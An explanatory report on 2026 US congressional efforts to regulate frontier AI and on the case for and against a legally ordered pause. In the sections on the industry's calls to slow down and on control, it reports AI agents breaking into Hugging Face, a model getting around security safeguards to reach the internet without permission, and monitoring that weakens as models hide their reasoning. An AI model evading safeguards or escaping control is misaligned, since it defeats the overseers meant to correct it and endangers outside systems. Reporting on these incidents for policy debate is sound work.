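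Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported in June that many Democrats preferred to legislate after the election, when they could claim more ownership of the result. KMXT's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), an NPR report, found the same preference in September. Waiting could give Democrats the committee chairs, but Trump could still veto their bill, so it made sense mainly for those who wanted a stronger bill than Cruz would accept.

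Cruz and Klobuchar both said at the end of September that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any markup would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and the start of the new Congress, and that he was "frustrated by that".

### Two bills that a single objection stopped

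Other senators tried to bypass the committee by asking for unanimous consent. The first was John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican who had warned in 2023 that Congress did not understand AI. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to include a kill switch in it. The company would decide when to use the switch, so the bill was milder than the House bills that would let a cabinet secretary order a shutdown.

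Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, but Kennedy refused because another study would mean more delay, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul's example is a fair criticism of a bill that defines "advanced" loosely, but a compute threshold would fix that problem faster than a committee would.

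Warner made the second attempt on 29 September. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, introduced with Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, would reportedly have created an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release. His July bill, S. 5061, had specified 21 days. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office, and the request failed. Two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, did pass the Senate (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

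Whatever Cruz thought of the board, he had reason to object, because passing the bill would have bypassed his committee and settled a question about testing that he was still negotiating with Klobuchar. Warner can hardly have expected every senator to agree to a new federal board a few days before they left to campaign. But the request took only a few minutes, and it made a Republican object publicly to an AI safety bill five weeks before an election.

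Both episodes say little about how many senators supported either bill, since neither received a roll-call vote.

### What the executive order and the accord require

The administration's policy rested on Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed on 2 June. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

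The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), binds federal agencies but not companies. It gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered". A developer can ask whether its model is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners". Under the order's wording, the 30 days end when the first outside partners receive the model, which is earlier than news reports often imply when they describe this as a review before public release.

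The tests measure only cyber abilities. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a biological virus would not be covered. Cruz's draft, which emphasized biological and nuclear threats, would have filled that gap.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so officials cannot use the order to create a licensing system. They can still restrict models under other laws, as the Trump administration did that same month when it used export controls against two Anthropic models. Congress can still require licences whenever it has the votes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the arrangement as voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing.

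Trump signed the accord of 29 September with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, but leaves open the possibility of later regulation, according to AP.

| | Executive Order 14409 | White House accord | Cruz-Klobuchar draft, as reported |
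|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Voluntary pledge | Unpublished draft |
| Who has a new legal duty | Federal agencies | Nobody | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Testing | Government tests of cyber abilities, if the developer agrees | Internal and external auditors | Government auditors |
| Power to block a model | None | None | Yes, with a challenge in federal court |

A signatory would break no law by ignoring the accord. But falsely telling customers that it was following the accord could count as a deceptive business practice. A company could avoid that legal risk by withdrawing openly.

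The administration's main reason for this approach, given in the order, is that the United States leads the world in AI because it refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". In posts on 14 September, Trump also claimed that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies" and wondered why an industry's leaders would ask for rules that could bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the White House event, argued that companies could slow down by themselves if they wanted to, and that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) sums up his position as "steady hands" but no legislation.

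Trump is partly right about existing powers, as the export controls in June showed. But those controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, so they are poorly suited to a model that runs on a server in California and endangers Americans. His puzzlement that executives asked for rules that would bankrupt them is a weaker argument against regulation. If the rules would ruin them, their request is evidence that they take the danger seriously. They may instead have asked because they expect the rules to hurt smaller rivals more, but in that case the rules would not bankrupt them.

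### The election and the quarrel over a committee

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. From January they will hold 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, counting the independents who sit with them, and at least 259 House seats to 173, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring reports that in one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined the two subjects, the result doesn't distinguish voters who fear advanced AI from those who fear higher electricity bills. In a clearer result, an AP-NORC poll in September found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast".

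The new majority first argued about which committee should handle AI. John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the two candidates for Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, for a "day one plan" on AI, and proposed a select committee to handle the subject in one place. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," he told the Associated Press. Van Hollen wanted a joint committee of both chambers. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who will chair the Finance Committee, asked for specifics, and Cruz said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense". Schumer won the leadership vote on 1 December without saying which approach he supported.

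In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel. In November, some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

A new committee could look at AI as a whole, but it would take months to hire staff and might spend that time going back over what senators learned at Schumer's forums in 2023. It would also need the existing chairs' cooperation unless the Senate let it write bills itself. The president has no say over such a committee, but Republicans could filibuster the resolution to create it.

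In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue that openness matters more. They partly blame Schumer's private forums for the failure of AI bills in that Congress, because neither the press nor the public could follow the proposals. That explanation is hard to test, since many bills with public hearings fail too. Still, the Cruz-Klobuchar talks repeated the practice, with companies and advocacy groups seeing a draft that voters could not read.

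### Senator Cantwell's framework

Cantwell chaired the Commerce Committee from 2021 to 2025 and is the obvious candidate to chair it again. Her plans therefore matter more than most, and she had published them on 7 October, a week after the talks stalled. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes six parts:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department, would write safety standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of control, and agents that escape their test environments.
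- Government and independent experts would test models continuously, and auditors would check that developers met the federal safeguards before releasing them.
- Developers would disclose serious risks and report incidents, such as losing control of an agent.
- Government and companies would develop defensive tools together, for example to find and repair software flaws.
- People would oversee AI decisions on jobs, health care and credit, and anyone affected could challenge them. Children and workers would get further protection.
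- The United States would work with allies on common standards and set up an emergency channel with China, like the Cold War "red phone" to Moscow.

The framework is an outline, not a bill, but it goes further than Cruz's description of his draft because it covers the kind of incident that happened in July. Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* praised its reliance on NIST standards, which are usually voluntary and easy to revise. But if auditors must confirm that a developer meets the standards before it can release a model, the standards are compulsory in practice. The bill's wording will determine whether a failed audit would keep a model off the market.

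The Cato Institute, which favours limited government, also regretted that the outline did not address the differences between state laws. Cantwell may have left this out deliberately, since it is the issue the parties find hardest to agree on and she opposes replacing state laws with a weak federal law.

If Cantwell returned as chair of the Commerce Committee, she would also decide whether Sanders's ban got a hearing, because the Senate sent his bill there. Her own framework relies on tests and audits instead of a pause. Sanders could still hold hearings on AI and jobs in the committee on health, education, labour and pensions, which he expects to lead.

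### The session after the election

By early December, the lame-duck session had produced one major law affecting AI, a permitting law that makes data centres easier to build. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance the bill, and Trump later signed it. A bill on AI infrastructure could therefore get 60 votes when the president and the industry did not object. Limits on chip exports were still pending in the defence bill.

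Congress had passed no safety rules for frontier models. AP reported on 4 December that several bills and drafts were circulating but lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas to include, whether to override state laws or whether to create a Senate committee. By then Cruz was saying he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, which suggests he no longer expected a markup in this one.

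Time was also short, because this Congress ends on 3 January. If a bill reached Trump after 22 December, Congress would end before his ten days to consider it were up. He could then block the bill by not signing it, and Congress could not override him.

Outside groups were meanwhile preparing for January. A group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s and costing at least $1 million, to halt all frontier development. Phil Aroneanu, its executive director, argued that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good laws. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats build on the March framework in which the White House asked Congress to protect children and hold down electricity costs. Doing so might avoid a veto, but the White House used the same framework to oppose a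 new AI regulator, so a bill that followed it closely would do little about frontier models.

### The votes in January 2027

The table shows how far the new majority falls short if every Democrat supports a bill, every Republican opposes it and everyone votes. The House figures are ranges because the count of 259 to 173 did not include three seats.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Missing |
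|---|---|---|---|
| Cloture in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Final passage in the Senate | 51 | 56 | None |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 259 to 262 | 28 to 31 |

Four Republican votes for cloture are plausible, but the senators who might provide them have supported different bills. Josh Hawley sponsors the testing bill, John Kennedy wants kill switches, Jerry Moran of Kansas signed the 2024 extreme-risk proposal, and Thune and Cruz spent September negotiating a duty of care. Hawley distrusts the industry, while Cruz wants federal rules to displace state ones. A concession that wins Cruz's vote could lose several Democrats, and if three of them refused to support the bill, it would need seven Republicans.

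A veto is the bigger obstacle. To override it, 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives would have to defy a president of their own party on a subject he cares about. Absences would hardly help, because all 56 Democratic senators would make up two-thirds of those voting only if 16 Republicans stayed away, and no party would allow that on an important vote.

A frontier safety bill will therefore probably become law only if Trump signs it or Congress attaches it to a must-pass bill that he is unwilling to veto. Budget reconciliation would avoid the filibuster, but Trump could still veto the bill.

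### What the new majority can do without either

Committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas by majority vote, and neither Republicans nor the president can stop them. If a company ignores a subpoena, the full Senate can ask a federal court to enforce it rather than rely on Trump's Justice Department to prosecute. Schumer has promised to investigate Nvidia's leadership and the administration. Committee chairs could also demand test results that a company never published.

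The Democratic majority can also block the president's nominees. With 44 Republican senators, a nominee will need at least six Democratic votes, even if the vice president breaks a tie. Democrats could, for example, refuse to confirm a new commerce secretary until the administration published its rules for deciding when a model is dangerous. The administration could leave an acting official in the post for a while, so the threat works best when Trump wants a particular person confirmed.

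Democrats can also protect state laws by not passing a bill that displaces them. This could matter more than anything they pass, since the party took full control of six more states in November and won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Attorneys general can investigate and sue developers, and state legislators can copy or strengthen the rules in California, New York and Illinois. Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for compulsory audits, told AP that aggressive state laws were one reason she saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress". More state rules would give developers that dislike them a stronger reason to ask Trump to sign a federal law.

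## The arguments for and against a pause ordered by law

In January 2027, Senator Bernie Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill to pause advanced AI. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also think AI is advancing too fast, but neither is asking Congress for a general pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The two companies accept much of what Sanders says about the danger and disagree with him mainly about what a pause would achieve.

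### The industry's calls to slow down

In a June 2026 blog post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief researcher, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier AI development when necessary. The post also listed building an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three goals, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

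On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The employees wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down together if they later had to. Gold's title slightly overstates this, because they did not ask for an immediate pause, as InfoCom points out in *Ερευνητές ζητούν από τις ΗΠΑ συντονισμό για τον ρυθμό ανάπτυξης της AI* (2026).

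Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow down now. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build its own successors, and that the Hugging Face breach had shown how a large group of agents could behave. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with much the same access as employees, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that governments seek an agreement with China. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked Amodei's essay to his own plan for a standards body that would test models and could eventually coordinate a slowdown.

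In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and a way to control the pace of frontier AI. He also wanted the government to be able to halt any model too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, to be relaxed as safety methods improve.

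### Control, and the cost of losing it

The argument for a pause ordered by law has four main premises:

1. Developers cannot reliably control their strongest systems.
2. A failure could be grave and irreversible.
3. Competition keeps each company from stopping alone.
4. A law can bind all of them.

Developers failed to control some of their systems in 2026. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that after the July breach, another OpenAI model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Monitoring is also getting harder. Researchers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, and Brockman warned that this may work less well as models do more of their computation without showing it (Business Today's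 *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

It is less clear that developers cannot control their systems. Amodei argues that the danger depends on how carefully companies build, test and monitor them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that by 30 November Anthropic had used the time from a training delay to help it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. That supports his view that care helps, but it also suggests that a leading company had missed a lot while working at full speed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts that AI can be built safely but doesn't explain why he believes it. Nobody can settle the question with today's models. But supporters of a pause don't have to prove that control is impossible, only that companies lack it now and are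 building stronger systems anyway.

The claim that a failure could be irreversible rests on forecasts, because the July breach hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The world could recover from that, so a permanent loss of human control is a larger claim. In 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, AP reports, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares building superintelligence to Russian roulette. One in four is worse than the one-in-six odds of Russian roulette, although "really, really badly" could include outcomes that people survive. These figures are personal judgements, and there are no data to calculate better ones. A government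 could think them far too high and still accept a large expense to avoid a small chance of permanent disaster.

### What the companies stopped on their own

Voluntary pauses in 2026 are the best evidence on whether competition keeps a company from stopping alone.

| Month | Company | What stopped | How long | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | The training |
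| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The run |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | No end date given | No restart date given |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining (the first main stage of training) of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Nothing yet |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better | Nothing yet |

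PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes the August pauses, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date the largest run restarted. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra six days after the restart. Common Dreams overstated Anthropic's pause when it reported that the company was halting development of its most advanced models. Anthropic postponed a training run and held back releases, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

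Companies can stop alone, at least for a few weeks, but they say it sets them back against competitors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of news and reactions.

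The pauses were also short compared with what the companies say they need. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, and six weeks is less than an eighth of a year. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before. The Straits Times describes METR's finding that month differently, saying that models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would without it. Both reports came too early to measure the effect of Anthropic's delay, but they show how large a speedup the delay would have to offset.

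Competition therefore limits how long a company is willing to stop alone, but doesn't prevent it from stopping. This weaker premise is still enough for the argument, since supporters of a pause want it to last much longer than six weeks.

### What a law would add

A law can make American developers stop together, so none of them loses ground to another. The government has already held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI on national security grounds, and the companies complied until it reversed the orders, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. The AI Futures Project, a research group, argues that the government could already require American companies to slow frontier development, and that this would take little time to set up. That argument concerns the government's capacity to enforce a slowdown, and Congress would still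 need enough votes to pass a law.

A law would also remove the antitrust risk of companies agreeing among themselves to slow down. Altman said any slowdown must not look like "collusion among the frontier labs". In September he added that companies could start improving safety without waiting for an antitrust exemption, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. That is true of work each company does on its own, but companies might need an exemption to agree to stop training.

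A pause also has to achieve something useful. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", which is a good reason to take a pause more seriously now than in 2023. But some faults may appear only in stronger models, so researchers would probably learn less from each extra month of a pause.

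Sanders's bill would waste some of the time gained by a pause, because its ban on modifying covered systems would also stop safety researchers from retraining a model to see how its behaviour changes. An exception for supervised research would fix this.

### Whether rivals would overtake

The most common objection to a pause is that China would keep developing AI. Representative Brett Guthrie said in October that "China's not going to stop", according to MeriTalk. President Trump also cited competition with China when he rejected a slowdown in September, according to Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness*. Amodei makes this argument more persuasively because he accepts the danger and still thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

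Mowshowitz replies that America's lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as export limits on chips. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the frontier by about four months. If every frontier developer were American and stopped for 12 months, foreign followers four months behind would catch up after roughly four months and have eight left to move ahead. How far they got in that time would depend on how fast they could progress with nobody to copy. The table measures progress in months at the old pace.

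| Followers' speed after drawing level | Their lead when the pause ends | Delay to the world's most advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as before | 8 months | 4 months |
| Half as fast | 4 months | 8 months |
| A quarter as fast | 2 months | 10 months |
| No progress without a leader to copy | None | 12 months |

If the United States pauses for a year and followers keep their pace, it gives up its lead and the world gains only four months. If followers depend entirely on copying, the world gains the full year and nobody overtakes the Americans. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. With a six-month gap, followers at full speed would end the year six months ahead of the Americans, and with a 12-month gap they would only draw level.

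The truth is probably between the top and bottom rows. Followers save effort because the leader has already shown what works, and some train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a method called distillation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to stop companies from doing this without permission, which suggests he thinks it helps them. But nobody has measured how much they would slow down without distillation. Four months is also an imperfect estimate of China's position, because some open models are American and Chinese companies may have better models they haven't released.

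In every row, a pause shorter than the gap lets followers come closer but never lets them take the lead. Congress could therefore order a three-month pause with less risk than a year-long one, and extend it only after checking how quickly others were catching up.

Another reply, which doesn't depend on the size of the gap, is that winning the race is valuable only if the winner can control what it builds. If nobody can control superintelligence, an American one might be as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one. Amodei worries about who builds it first partly because he expects developers to learn to control it.

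### An agreement with China

If rivals paused too, there would be less reason to fear that they would pull ahead. Altman says OpenAI most clearly needs the government's help with international coordination. According to InfoCom, Anthropic has said that a credible slowdown would require an international agreement that each side could verify. Such an agreement would have to limit things that inspectors can check.

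| What the agreement limits | What inspectors could check | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | The number and location of advanced chips | Smuggled chips, or computing rented abroad |
| The size of training runs | Electricity use and data centre records | A run divided among several sites |
| AI's role in building new AI | Researchers' work, with evaluators inside the company | Secret projects at another site |
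| The release of models | Products on sale | Internal or military use |

InfoCom adds that the parties would have to decide what event triggers a slowdown, who certifies that everyone is complying and when the limits end. Nuclear testing was easier to police in one respect, because instruments can detect a large underground explosion from another continent. A satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

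Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem within a company. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But Mowshowitz reports that companies are not giving evaluators access to everything employees can see, partly to protect their intellectual property. If American companies hesitate to show their secrets to evaluators they chose themselves, the American and Chinese governments will be far more reluctant to admit each other's inspectors.

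The United States and China have made a modest start. In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Axios reported at the time that the two governments had also agreed to hold a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November. As of early December they had announced no limits on AI development and no inspections. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a conflict, but it doesn't slow AI development.

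China has little reason so far to trust the American proposals. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development" (quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Amodei proposed cooperation in that essay, but he also asked for tighter limits on chip sales to China. Those limits may give China a reason to negotiate, but they also make it easier to portray a slowdown as a way to keep China behind.

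In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good, even though its earlier plan put international coordination first. A domestic system would at least let officials test inspection methods before proposing them abroad. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The answer would show whether Amodei's real objection is China or the loss of AI's benefits. In the second case, an agreement with China wouldn't change his mind.

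### What a delay would cost

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He has a personal reason to dislike delay, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A year's pause could mean that other patients also die before a cure is found.

Sanders's pause would let people, including doctors and scientists, keep using existing models. It would postpone the benefits of future models, whereas a catastrophe could destroy them for good. If advanced AI would bring equal benefits every year for a century, losing one of those years would reduce the total by about 1 per cent. A one-year pause would therefore be worthwhile if it cut the chance of losing everything by more than one percentage point, and a five-year pause if it cut it by more than five. The calculation is unfair to people who would die during the pause and miss the later benefits.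 It also assumes that the delay would make a catastrophe less likely, which depends on how developers used the time.

A pause might also end with a sudden jump in progress. If companies doubled their stock of chips during a one-year pause, and researchers found methods that halved the computing power needed for a given ability, the first training run afterwards could have four times the effective computing power of the last one before the pause. Developers would skip the intermediate models, in which they might have found problems that were still small. Altman came close to this objection in 2023, when he complained that nobody had said what should happen after the proposed six-month pause.

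A jump in AI capabilities after a pause would not normally take AI beyond the level it would have reached without one. The harm would come from reaching that level all at once, and officials could reduce it by lifting the pause in steps. Under Sanders's bill, they could raise the compute threshold a little each year and approve models one by one. Altman and Brockman also propose a series of thresholds, and developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Limiting new data centres during the pause would also make the jump smaller.

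### Defining and detecting what is banned

One objection to a pause ordered by law is that officials can't define what they want to stop. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points out that most frontier AI laws assume that larger pretraining runs produce more capable models, so a pause based on that assumption could miss advances that companies make in other ways. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, makes the broader point that definitions in current bills may not fit future models.

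As a partial answer, OpenAI has suggested basing thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and using other tests alongside it. Developers can track perplexity during training, so they could stop a run when it reached the limit. But perplexity is harder for outsiders to check than compute. It also depends on the text that testers choose, and it may not reveal skills that a model gains later through reinforcement learning or better tools. A law could therefore use a compute threshold to select projects, then apply several tests of ability to them.

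Detecting a secret training run would be harder than writing a definition. But the largest runs need so many chips that few organisations could hide one inside the United States, and employees could report it. Detection would become harder as better methods let smaller groups train equally capable systems, which is another reason to prefer a pause with a fixed end to an indefinite one.

### Who would gain from the rules

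Some critics suspect that the companies want rules that suit them. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, quotes the accusation but concludes that Clark and Amodei sincerely believe what they say. Freedom Bunker reports that after the November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argued that if rules apply only to companies that can afford large legal teams, those companies will write the rules and shut out newcomers.

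The companies' financial interests don't clearly settle the debate over a pause. Anthropic went public in November, two weeks before Amodei's second essay, and Alberto notes that some readers had dismissed the first as marketing for the share sale. Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because that would be "ill-advised" while concern about safety was growing. He gave up little, since his finance chief had already told staff that the company might go public as early as 2027 (International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*).

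Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. A company looking for lenient rules would normally want the opposite. But Anthropic already does some of what he wants to make compulsory, and the tighter chip controls he supports would hurt its Chinese competitors. People can believe in a danger and also prefer the remedies that burden them least, so Congress should judge each proposal by its likely effects.

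A general pause could favour established companies. Under Sanders's bill, they could keep selling their existing large models, while a newcomer could not train one. But they would also lose the growth that their investors are paying for. None of their leaders is asking for a pause, which would be strange if it benefited them overall.

Le Pogam also asks who would control the officials with power over the companies. Safeguards that suit emergency orders, such as time limits and early review by a judge, would also suit a pause.

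### What polls say about a pause

In the September AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of Americans called AI's development "too fast". AP presents this as evidence that the public "overwhelmingly wants the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control", but people can dislike the pace for other reasons, such as losing their jobs. AP's article omits the full question and the number of people interviewed, so readers can't judge how the wording affected the answers or how large the margin of error is.

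The result shows that worry about the pace of AI is common, but not that most Americans want a pause ordered by law. Someone who wants warning labels on chatbots and someone who wants to ban superintelligence could give the same answer. A better poll would specify the pause's length and the systems it covered, and ask whether people would still support it if China continued developing AI or if new medicines were delayed by a year.

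### When a narrower law would be enough

Evidence that AI is dangerous doesn't by itself show that Congress should order a pause. Different problems call for different laws.

| What the evidence shows | The law it supports |
|---|---|
| Companies test their own models badly | Compulsory testing and independent audits |
| One particular system is dangerous | An emergency order |
| Companies profit from risks that fall on others | Liability for harm |
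| AI speeds up AI research faster than people can check the results | A waiting period before new models join that research |
| Training itself is dangerous, and nobody can tell in advance which systems are safe | A pause on a whole class of systems |

The incidents of 2026 strongly support the first three laws. They also support a waiting period, but less certainly, because the problem it is meant to prevent is only beginning to appear. Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. Anthropic has started with 14 days. If a company finished a new model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of AI research for about 12 per cent of the time before the next one was finished, and a 90-day wait would keep it out for 75 per cent. Research would slow by less than this,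 because the company could keep using its previous model.

Anthropic exempts safety work from its wait. The exemption is sensible but hard to police, since a tool that finds faults in a model can also help make it more capable. Embedded evaluators with full access could judge the doubtful cases. The wait would be much easier to impose than a pause because companies could keep training and selling models, and a delay of two or three months is shorter than the four-month gap in Epoch AI's estimate.

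The case for a pause becomes much stronger if testing and monitoring stop working. Audits, emergency orders and waiting periods all depend on people being able to find out what a model can do and what it is trying to do. Altman and Brockman say their first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Congress could turn this into a law that stops a company from training more capable systems once it can no longer monitor the ones it has. The company could resume training when outside evaluators confirm that it can monitor them again.
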